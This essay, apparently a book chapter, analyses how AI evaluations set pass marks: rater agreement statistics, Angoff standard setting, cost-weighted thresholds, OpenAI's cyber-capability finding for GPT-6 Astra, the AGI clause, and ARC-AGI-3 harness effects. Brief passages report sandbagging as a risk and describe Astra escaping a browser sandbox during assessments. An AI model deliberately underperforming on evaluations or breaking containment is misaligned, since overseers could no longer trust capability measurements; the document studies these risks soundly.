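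GDPval can still compare models reasonably well, because much of the disagreement between raters averages out over 1,980 comparisons. Much less would average out in a pass/fail test that relied on one expert's opinion of each of 20 answers.

### Agreement gate by gate

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the few suites that report rater agreement for each of their gates. It grades the maturity of AI agents as software, not general intelligence or even the ability of the underlying model. An agent's released version earns zero to seven "stripes" for features such as limits on how long it can run and protection for passwords. The paper is relevant here because language models give the ratings and fixed gates turn them into a verdict.

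Three judges from the Claude Sonnet family rated 30 public agents from 0 to 3 on 40 capabilities, using the agents' code and documentation. To earn any stripes, an agent needs at least 1 on each of four basic capabilities. To earn more than one, it also needs at least 2 on each safety capability that applies to it. A rating below the required level is a shortfall. The table shows seven of the capabilities that have a required level.

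| Capability | Required rating | Alpha | AC1 | Agreement on shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose documented | 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | no shortfalls |
| Runnable from documented steps | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | no shortfalls |
| Failures surfaced | 2 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Untrusted input separated | 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Consequential actions controlled | 2 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Generated code isolated | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
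| Runs bounded | 2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The judges scored "Purpose documented" on whether a newcomer could tell from the documentation what the agent is for. They gave 7 ones and 81 twos. If those marks were shuffled, two marks for the same agent would differ 2 × 7 × 81 / (88 × 87) = 14.8% of the time. An alpha of 0.69 means observed disagreement was about 31% of that, or 4.5%, which corresponds to a split vote on two of the 30 agents.

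The 95% interval for this alpha runs from −0.02 to 1.00. Naik and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing 30 agents at random from their sample, with some agents drawn more than once and others left out. All seven ones belong to a handful of agents. Agreement is perfect if a draw leaves out the two split votes, but alpha can fall to about zero if the draw keeps a stray 1 and leaves out the agents that all the judges gave a 1. Because the estimate depends on which few agents are in the sample, 0.69 is very weak evidence of how well the judges agree.

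It is even less informative about the gate, which requires only a rating of 1. Every rating met that requirement, so the judges always agreed on the verdict and AC1 is 1.00. But since no agent fell short, their agreement doesn't show that they would recognise one that did.

"Failures surfaced" asks whether the agent reports or handles its errors instead of hiding them. Its AC1 of 0.92 looks excellent, but when one judge found a shortfall, another judge agreed only 25% of the time. For "Consequential actions controlled", which covers such things as asking a person before taking an action with real effects, the pattern is reversed. AC1 is only 0.63 because the ratings divide almost evenly between passes and shortfalls, but agreement on shortfalls is 82%. A builder who trusted AC1 would rely on the wrong gate. (Naik and colleagues define agreement on shortfalls in words that would give 20% in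 the two-expert example, but their figures fit the calculation that gives one third.)

The original rule in AgentStripes labels a capability "experimental" if alpha is below 0.667, the lowest value that Krippendorff accepts for tentative conclusions. This rule flags "Runnable", even though raters never disagreed on its gate verdicts. For the next version, AgentStripes proposes applying the rule to agreement on shortfalls instead, which would no longer flag "Runnable" but would still flag "Failures surfaced" and "Untrusted input separated". Removing those two from the gates would change the level of 2 of the 30 agents.

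The evidence judges see can matter more than who the judges are. When a new panel worked from the same files as the previous panel, it gave 27 of 30 agents the same level, with a kappa of 0.79. In another comparison, of 22 agents, the panel was new and most of the sets of files had also changed. Only 11 agents kept their level, and kappa was 0.09, close to what chance would produce.

Alpha for the individual ratings was still 0.81 in that second comparison, because it covered only the capabilities that both panels had rated. It left out 116 of the 219 ratings that changed, where one panel saw enough of the code to decide and the other declined to rate what it couldn't see. A missing rating can lower an agent's reported level, so alpha understated how much the panels' differences could affect the results.

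All these figures measure consistency within one model family using one prompt. Naik and colleagues used no human raters and warn that the judges' errors are likely to be correlated.

### Matching human agreement is not enough

Developers often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This is a weak test, though the comparison is sensible, since it would be unfair to demand 95% agreement from a judge when experts agree with each other 71% of the time.

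A judge that passes every answer without reading it would agree with each expert on 94 of the 100 answers in the example, while the experts agree with each other on 92. Its AC1 would also be higher, at 0.94 against 0.91. Its kappa and its agreement on failures would both be zero. The judge would be useless for deciding who passes, but it would still meet the standard of human agreement on two of the five measures.

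Real judges read the answers, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether their disagreements with experts favour the system. A judge that disagrees with an expert on eight answers, always in the system's favour, has the same agreement rate as two experts who disagree on eight answers of the same test, with each expert more lenient on four.

A judge can agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another, because it can learn which answer most of them prefer. Suppose that, in every GDPval comparison, the same share q of experts would choose the more popular piece of work. Leaving ties aside, two experts would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². To match the experts' 70.8% agreement rate, q must be about 82%. A judge that always chose the more popular work would then agree with a single expert about 82% of the time.

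At the other extreme, experts might be unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. Two experts would again agree 71% of the time, but no judge could agree with an expert more often than that. GDPval's automated grader could therefore be 5 to 17 points below the best possible judge, depending on how the disagreements are spread. Reporting how often all three graders of the same work agreed would help narrow that range.

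### No value of kappa is always high enough

Researchers often treat a kappa above 0.6 as good and one above 0.8 as excellent, but kappa depends on the share of answers that are good as well as on how accurate the raters are. Suppose two raters each make a mistake on a random 4% of answers. Their kappa is 0.85 if half the answers are good and 0.39 if 97% are good.

The lower kappa reflects a real problem. When 97% of answers are good, more than half of each rater's fail verdicts are mistakes, because there are so many good answers to fail by accident. This makes the fail verdicts unreliable. The change in kappa also means that a single cutoff can't suit every suite, and that a builder can raise kappa by adding obviously bad answers from a weak system to the check.

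Kappa can also be high even when a judge is lenient enough to change the chance of passing the gate. Suppose an expert passes 80 of 100 answers, and a judge passes the same 80 plus 5 that the expert fails. Kappa is 0.83, which most researchers would call excellent. But the judge has passed a quarter of the answers the expert failed, raising the measured success rate from 80% to 85%. The chance of passing the 18-of-20 gate nearly doubles, to 40%.

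People building a gate would learn more from four counts: the answers both raters passed, the answers both failed, and the answers each rater failed alone. Anyone can use these counts to calculate kappa, AC1 and agreement on failures, and to see which rater is more lenient. Confidence intervals are just as important, because two shared failures out of 100 answers are too few to estimate agreement on failures well.

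### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Two experts might mark the library plan differently because one of them overlooked the closed bridge. If she changes her mark when the other points it out, it was a mistake. They might also differ because one thinks "borrow a neighbour's van" is an adequate fallback and the other doesn't. If both keep their marks after hearing each other's reasons, they disagree about what makes a good plan. Having each rater mark the same answer again a few weeks later also helps tell these cases apart, because a rater who contradicts herself probably wasn't applying a consistent standard.

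GDPval's disagreements probably include both oversights and differences in taste. Its graders could consider style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so an expert who cares most about presentation and one who cares most about correct calculations could rank the two models differently without either making a mistake. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and prompting it to check its work and layout raised its win rate by five percentage points. The graders' detailed written reasons could be used to separate oversights from differences in taste, but the 70.8% figure combines them.

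In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure for human marking. They tested whether agents told to behave like children of different ages would perform at those levels, using tasks modelled on a well-known children's intelligence test. Two people independently gave each open-ended answer 0, 1 or 2 points, without knowing which model had written it, what age the model was imitating or what the researchers hoped to find. If they disagreed, a third person decided. GPT-5.4 suggested scores and flagged ambiguous answers, but no score in the final results came from the model alone.

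Hiding the target age mattered because a rater who knew it might give higher marks to the supposedly older children and create the trend the study was looking for. Some clues would remain, since an answer in simple words sounds younger, much as em dashes could give away OpenAI's models in GDPval.

The third opinion decides the score but doesn't explain why the first two raters disagreed. In describing the marking, Shen and colleagues don't say how often that happened, and the final scores would look equally firm whether the raters disagreed on 2% of answers or 40%.

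Adding raters reduces errors caused by carelessness. If three people each overlook the closed bridge 20% of the time, independently, a majority of them will overlook it only about 10% of the time. But adding raters won't settle what counts as an adequate fallback. If 60% of experts accept the neighbour's van and 40% don't, a larger panel will usually pass the plan, and the 40% will still think it should fail. If the builders instead wrote into the rubric that a fallback must use something the volunteers already have, raters would agree more often, because the builders would have made the choice for them.

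## Where to put the pass mark: exam boards, AI laboratories and the declaration of AGI

The builders of the invented suite also chose its pass mark, 18 out of 20. However well they write the items and mark the answers, they can't tell from the results whether it should have been 16 or 19 instead. Exam boards face the same problem when they license doctors. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* counts more than 30 methods of standard setting, as choosing a pass mark is called, and focuses mainly on the one named after William Angoff. Boards use the Angoff method for the first part of the US medical licensing exam and for the British tests of some doctors trained abroad, according to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*.

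### How the Angoff method works

Each expert on a panel estimates, for every test item, the chance that a barely competent candidate would get it right. Some experts find it hard to put a probability on one imaginary person, so they picture 100 such candidates and estimate how many would succeed. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that expert expects from a barely competent candidate. The pass mark is the average of these sums across the panel.

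Suppose five experts do this for the 20 planning items. The table shows their estimates for three items and their totals for all 20.

| Expert | Flooded library | Night-shift rota | Conference timetable | Total for all 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 70% | 60% | 13.5 |
| B | 70% | 75% | 85% | 15.0 |
| C | 75% | 90% | 80% | 16.0 |
| D | 90% | 85% | 80% | 17.0 |
| E | 95% | 90% | 95% | 18.5 |

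The average is 16, so the panel would set a lower mark than the builders did. But the totals have a standard deviation of 1.9, so the standard error of the average is 1.9/√5, or 0.85. With only five experts, the 95% interval for the mark runs from about 13.6 to 18.4. A system with a true success rate of 80% passes 91% of the time if the mark is 14, 63% if it is 16 and 21% if it is 18. More items would reduce the effect of chance on the system's score, but the experts would still disagree about the mark.

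*Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method*, a study of the Korean medical licensing exam, compares several ways to allow for such errors, including subtracting the panel's standard error or its standard deviation from the average. In the example, these lower the mark to about 15.1 and 14.1 respectively. Subtracting favours borderline candidates. A builder who worried more about false claims of AGI would add to the average instead.

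Much of the disagreement arises because experts can have very different people in mind when they imagine the candidate. In a common variant, panel members see each other's estimates and then estimate again. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites evidence that this brings their estimates closer together. In another study it cites, group discussion also reduced the spread of the estimates but didn't bring them any closer to how candidates actually performed. Model judges have shown the same pattern of greater agreement without greater accuracy.

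*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls these estimates practically impossible to make, and treats the choice of a pass mark as policy-making rather than mathematics. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* says that there is no gold standard, and that the result depends on the method and the panel. The advantage of the Angoff method is that outsiders can see who chose the mark, what they had in mind and how much their estimates differed.

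Of the suites discussed so far, the AGI Score comes closest to this, because it uses AP grades that an exam board defined for another purpose. But most of its other marks are unexplained round numbers. GDPval has no pass mark.

An Angoff panel for AGI would have a harder job than a medical one, because examiners have taught many weak students but nobody has seen a system that is only just generally intelligent. The panel could instead imagine an adult who only just counts as well educated, or the builders could find such adults and test them. Either way, the pass mark would be based on human performance, and the same score could mean something different for an AI system. An adult who gets 16 planning items right probably makes the usual human mistakes on the other four. An AI system might fail all four for one reason, such as ignoring closed bridges, and that weakness could ruin most real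 plans.

### The cost of each mistake

A panel can estimate what a competent candidate would score, but the best pass mark also depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a system has the ability in question. If the builders declare that it does, their expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false pass). If they don't, it is p × C(false fail). Declaring the ability is the cheaper option when

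(1 − p) × C(false pass) < p × C(false fail),

which rearranges to

p > C(false pass) / (C(false pass) + C(false fail)).

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to put a new system under stricter security, and p is the probability that the system has general intelligence. Needless security does 1 unit of harm, mostly through delays, and leaving a generally intelligent system unguarded does 19. The laboratory should tighten security if p is above 5%. It is also deciding whether to announce AGI. A false announcement does 9 units of harm because it misleads investors and governments, and failing to announce real AGI does 1. The laboratory should announce AGI only if p is above 90%.

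A laboratory can turn these probabilities into pass marks. Suppose a system with general intelligence gets 95% of items right in the long run and one without it gets 80%. Suppose also that, before the test, the laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its system has general intelligence, which is odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the chance of the observed score if the system has general intelligence, divided by the chance of that score if it doesn't. A system with general intelligence scores exactly 18 out of 20 about 18.9% of the time, and one without it does so about 13.7% of the time, so the new odds are 0.25 × 18.9/13.7, or 0.34, which is a probability of 26%.

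| Score out of 20 | Probability of general intelligence | Stricter security (above 5%) | Announcement (above 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5% | no | no |
| 17 | 7% | yes | no |
| 18 | 26% | yes | no |
| 19 | 62% | yes | no |
| 20 | 89% | yes | no |

The builders' pass mark of 18 is wrong for both decisions. It is too high for the precaution, which a score of 17 already justifies, and too low for the announcement, which even a perfect score doesn't justify. The exact figures depend on the invented starting point. If the laboratory had begun at 50%, a perfect score would have raised the probability to 97%, enough to announce. People who disagree about how close AGI is will therefore disagree about what the same score proves.

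They may also disagree about the losses, which often fall on different people. A laboratory bears the losses from its own delays, but the public bears much of the harm if a dangerous system gets out. If the laboratory counted only 1 of the 19 units of harm as its own, it would wait until p reached 50% before taking the precaution.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

AI laboratories already make decisions like this about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A "pass" here indicates a dangerous capability, so a false pass means treating a safe model as dangerous.

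In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working programs to exploit them (zero-day exploits). It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

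Neither definition contains a score. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The framework doesn't publish these scores. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results, can ask for deeper investigation by experts, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. The final judgement about a level is "holistic" and considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests are.

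If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it hasn't reached either level and stop there. The thresholds work like cutoffs in medical screening, where a positive result leads to more tests and a negative one usually doesn't. They should be low under the cost rule. OpenAI's view of its tests supports this, since it treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do because users may later find better prompts or tools.

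OpenAI's largest test of this process so far was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It then paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network access and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

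OpenAI gave its verdict on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser's security sandbox and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

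Like the planning test, this one has only twenty items, but luck matters less here. A model is very unlikely to break out of a hardened browser by guessing, so one success is strong evidence that it has the skill. But even a perfect record on known flaws wouldn't show that it can find new ones, which the definition requires.

The weak point is the word "many", because OpenAI doesn't say how many systems would count, and a browser and an operating system are only two. OpenAI judged from the evidence "all together" that Astra met the definition, which seems reasonable given the consequences of a mistake. If it was wrong, it spent time and money on unnecessary safeguards, but wrongly putting Astra at High could have meant that a model able to attack critical systems went through development without enough protection.

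"Cannot rule out" is also a better rule for starting precautions than waiting for a finding of Critical. It let OpenAI act 25 days earlier, when the probability was presumably lower but already high enough. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly applies some safeguards before its models reach the levels it considers critical, and in April 2026 it added another set of levels to track in some areas.

### Thresholds with numbers in them

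A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for AI research if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is similar but lower, requiring a sustained twofold speed-up.

Applying a number like this still takes a lot of judgement, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. Suppose a laboratory usually makes 10 units of progress a year and this year makes 20. Progress has doubled, but if the laboratory also bought more computers, which would have raised progress to 15 on their own, AI sped up research by only a third. The laboratory has to decide what a unit of progress is and estimate the 15, and an error of a few units could change the verdict.

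Requiring the speed-up to last guards against counting one unusually fast month. It also delays a finding that the threshold has been met until the faster research has been going on for some time, which is a drawback for a safety threshold. OpenAI recognises this and calls its fivefold criterion a lagging indicator. The superhuman research scientist criterion is meant to give early warning but has no numerical threshold.

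For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic separates help with known weapons (its CB-1 threshold) from help with novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI's High and Critical levels make much the same distinction. A model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful", so even after a perfect experiment, someone would have to decide how much help is too much.

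### Four successes against five

The most direct way to test for such help is to give AI to some novices, withhold it from others and compare their laboratory work. One randomised trial did this with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 novices with AI help succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helped. With nine successes in all, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. At the upper end, AI would have doubled the success rate. If AI did double a novice's chances, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference at most about a quarter of the time. A trial would need more than 600 novices to have an 80% chance of finding one.

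So the result is evidence against a very large effect, such as AI enabling half the novices to succeed, but not against a smaller effect that might still worry a government. This trial couldn't make a laboratory 95% sure that its model was harmless. The models have also improved since, and a null result for an old model is weak evidence about a new one.

### A panel to verify AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its agreement with Microsoft, its main investor, limited Microsoft's rights once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the two companies tried to define AGI more precisely. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an undisclosed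 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion.

The profit threshold was a number, so accountants could have usefully debated whether it had been met. But profit has little to do with intelligence, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues left economic value out of the AGI Score.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it would make the payments over a longer period. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified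 AGI sooner.

An independent panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from a false pass and Microsoft from a false fail, so neither could credibly set the pass mark alone. But the announcement named no test and no panel members. A week later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had published no clear definition or criteria either.

The arrangement now appears to be over. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,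 has since said the term is no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

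Two days before the launch, OpenAI had supported its finding about Astra's cyber capabilities with benchmarks, fresh test items and expert investigations. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, the claim of AGI would need stronger evidence than the cyber finding, but it had much less. Brockman could say in his defence that he was giving an opinion, and OpenAI did not formally declare AGI. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", for which no one can set a pass mark.

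### Should laboratories fix their thresholds in advance?

The main argument for setting a threshold in advance is that people judge more fairly before they know whom a rule will hurt. A laboratory that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to decide that the model falls short of a dangerous level. A threshold published a year earlier makes that harder, because outsiders can compare the decision with the promise. It also gives engineers something to prepare for. OpenAI says it created its framework in 2023, well before its models came near these levels, to plan what it would do when they did.

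Setting thresholds in advance matters even more if laboratories want to hold each other to limits. In November 2026, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The laboratories would need a shared way to tell when a system had reached the next step. Otherwise, each could choose the test on which its own model was most likely to score below the threshold.

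The first argument against fixing a pass mark in advance is that tests go out of date quickly. If OpenAI had defined its Critical level in advance as a score on ExploitBench, it would have relied on a test whose answers Astra might have seen. Developers can also use a published mark to see exactly how much capability they can build without triggering the safeguards. A capable model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists this as a risk to study and suggests assuming the highest score the model could plausibly have got.

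Fixed definitions don't bind a laboratory that can change what follows from them. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must disclose it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the framework doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". On 18 August 2026, two weeks before it placed Astra at the Critical level, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching those levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

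There are good reasons to revise rules written for weaker models. But when a laboratory revises its rules just as they begin to apply, outsiders have to trust that it would have made the same changes without a product waiting for release.

A laboratory could keep most of the benefits of commitment by fixing the mark that starts an investigation and leaving the final verdict to judgement. OpenAI could do this with its indicative thresholds if it published their values before testing each model. When a model crossed one, outsiders would know that the Safety Advisory Group had a decision to make, and could ask for the group's reasons. OpenAI could replace an outdated test, but would have to publish the new mark before seeing the next model's score.

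## ARC-AGI: what the human comparison and the harness do to a score

The ARC-AGI tests consist of coloured-grid puzzles and small video games. A program checks whether the test-taker has drawn the right grid or won the game, so scoring needs no expert panel or model judge. Even so, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same hidden games in September 2026.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs the series. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it can learn anything that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. The tests therefore avoid language and specialist knowledge, and measure how well a test-taker works out unfamiliar rules. They also need human results for comparison, which are harder to interpret than the marking.

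### A grid puzzle and a game without instructions

An ARC-AGI-2 task usually shows two to four pairs of grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the input into the output, and the test-taker has to draw the output for a new input. In a made-up example, each input has a strip along the top containing a red shape with one hole, a blue shape with two and a green shape with three, and several grey shapes below the strip. In the output, each grey shape takes the colour of the strip shape with the same number of holes. The test-taker has to notice that the strip is a key and that the number of holes, not size, determines the colour. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. According to *Think Fast* (2026), which uses these puzzles to study AI reasoning, random guessing scores about 0%.

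ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) wrote out some of the rules of BP35, a game with nine levels. Pressing left moves the player one cell unless a solid block is in the way. When gravity points up, the player rises if the cell above is clear. Clicking on a green support removes it. One person in their study thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the game didn't respond as expected.

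Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for a competition, and very few people can access them. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, but ARC Prize reversed the balance because it believes developers' models had learned the older format. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

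### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested the ARC-AGI-2 tasks on about 400 people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that ARC Prize then removed from the evaluation sets every task that fewer than two people had solved. Humans can therefore solve 100% of the remaining tasks, but the average test-taker scored 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

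The gap between those two figures is easy to produce. If ten people try a task and each has a 30% chance of solving it, at least two of them succeed 85% of the time. A task that most people fail can therefore easily stay in the set and count towards the 100%. The rule does show that people can solve these tasks without special training, but the 100% is the panel's combined result. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which is below the panel's combined result and 30 points above the average person on it.

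For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and tested them in person in San Francisco on a total of 414 candidate games. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt and at most 30 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level, and developers revised games that fell short. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, and it didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer. Both exclusions are reasonable, but they probably make the human results look somewhat better.

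ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games. In total, players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played R11L finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35. At least ten of the BP35 players cleared six or more of its nine levels, so an unfinished game isn't necessarily a bad performance. ARC Prize itself describes the people who tried each game as a "small uncontrolled panel".

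### How a game becomes a percentage

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency, meaning how few actions a system takes compared with people. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system takes, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A system that needs as many actions as the baseline gets 100%, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a finished level is normally 4%. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.)

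A game's score is an average of its level scores, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system has finished. In a five-level game, a system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and never solves the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%, while one that solves all five with twice the baseline number of actions gets only 25%. The overall score is therefore not the share of games solved, although commentators sometimes read it that way. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, for example, Alberto took a score of 7.8% to mean that the model solves fewer than one game in ten.

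The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, so those who got stuck don't affect it. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values, which here is 40. The four finishers score 115%, 115%, 100% and 44%, and the other six score zero. All ten people average 37% on a level where the human baseline counts as 100%.

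OpenAI used the official game logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low human figure, because its own model had just scored 38.3%, but the estimate fits well with the 42% of plays that ended in a finished game. The estimate is about half of what Alberto assumed when he wrote that humans "reliably score >90%".

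The forum critic momom2 calls the comparison "basically p-hacking" (*momom2's Shortform*), which means choosing an analysis to get the desired result. The objection to the baseline is right, but the accusation goes too far for the launch results. In March 2026, the best models scored about half a percent, roughly what a model would get by matching the baseline on the easy first level of six games and failing everything else. That is far below ordinary people on any reasonable measure, so the choice of human baseline matters only once models score in the range of ordinary people.

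ARC Prize has also changed the baseline. At launch it was the second-best of about ten players, and each level's score was capped at 100%. One lucky run could set a very demanding standard, so ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the cap to 115%. In the example above, the old rule would have given the ten people an average of 28%. The best score at launch was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. After the change, the best was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, which had started at 0.25%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which looser scoring can't explain, so something else must have changed as well.

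### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees on each turn and what it can remember. The 2026 results are hard to interpret without taking the harness into account.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March, rescored) | official | semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | semi-private | 7.8% |
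| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | official | semi-private | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |

When OpenAI looked into Sol's low score in July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the reasoning, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI turned on two features it already used in ChatGPT. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, Sol's score on the public games nearly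 tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now tests models in two setups. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing memory. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers asked for. The adapter scores are all between 96.7% and 99.9%.

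The 96.7% score came with the reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this because the score beats Astra's best Standard score by 34 points. If "none" means that Astra did no private reasoning, there was little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handled the history. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately. It also runs each setting only once, so luck may explain some odd results, such as a Standard score of 35.2% with no reasoning but 17.5% with a little.

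The comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, uses scores from two different harnesses. TNW, which had also published the comparison, later pointed this out. On the official harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Cost also makes the comparison with older models less exact, because ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000 and every Astra run cost more than $17,000.

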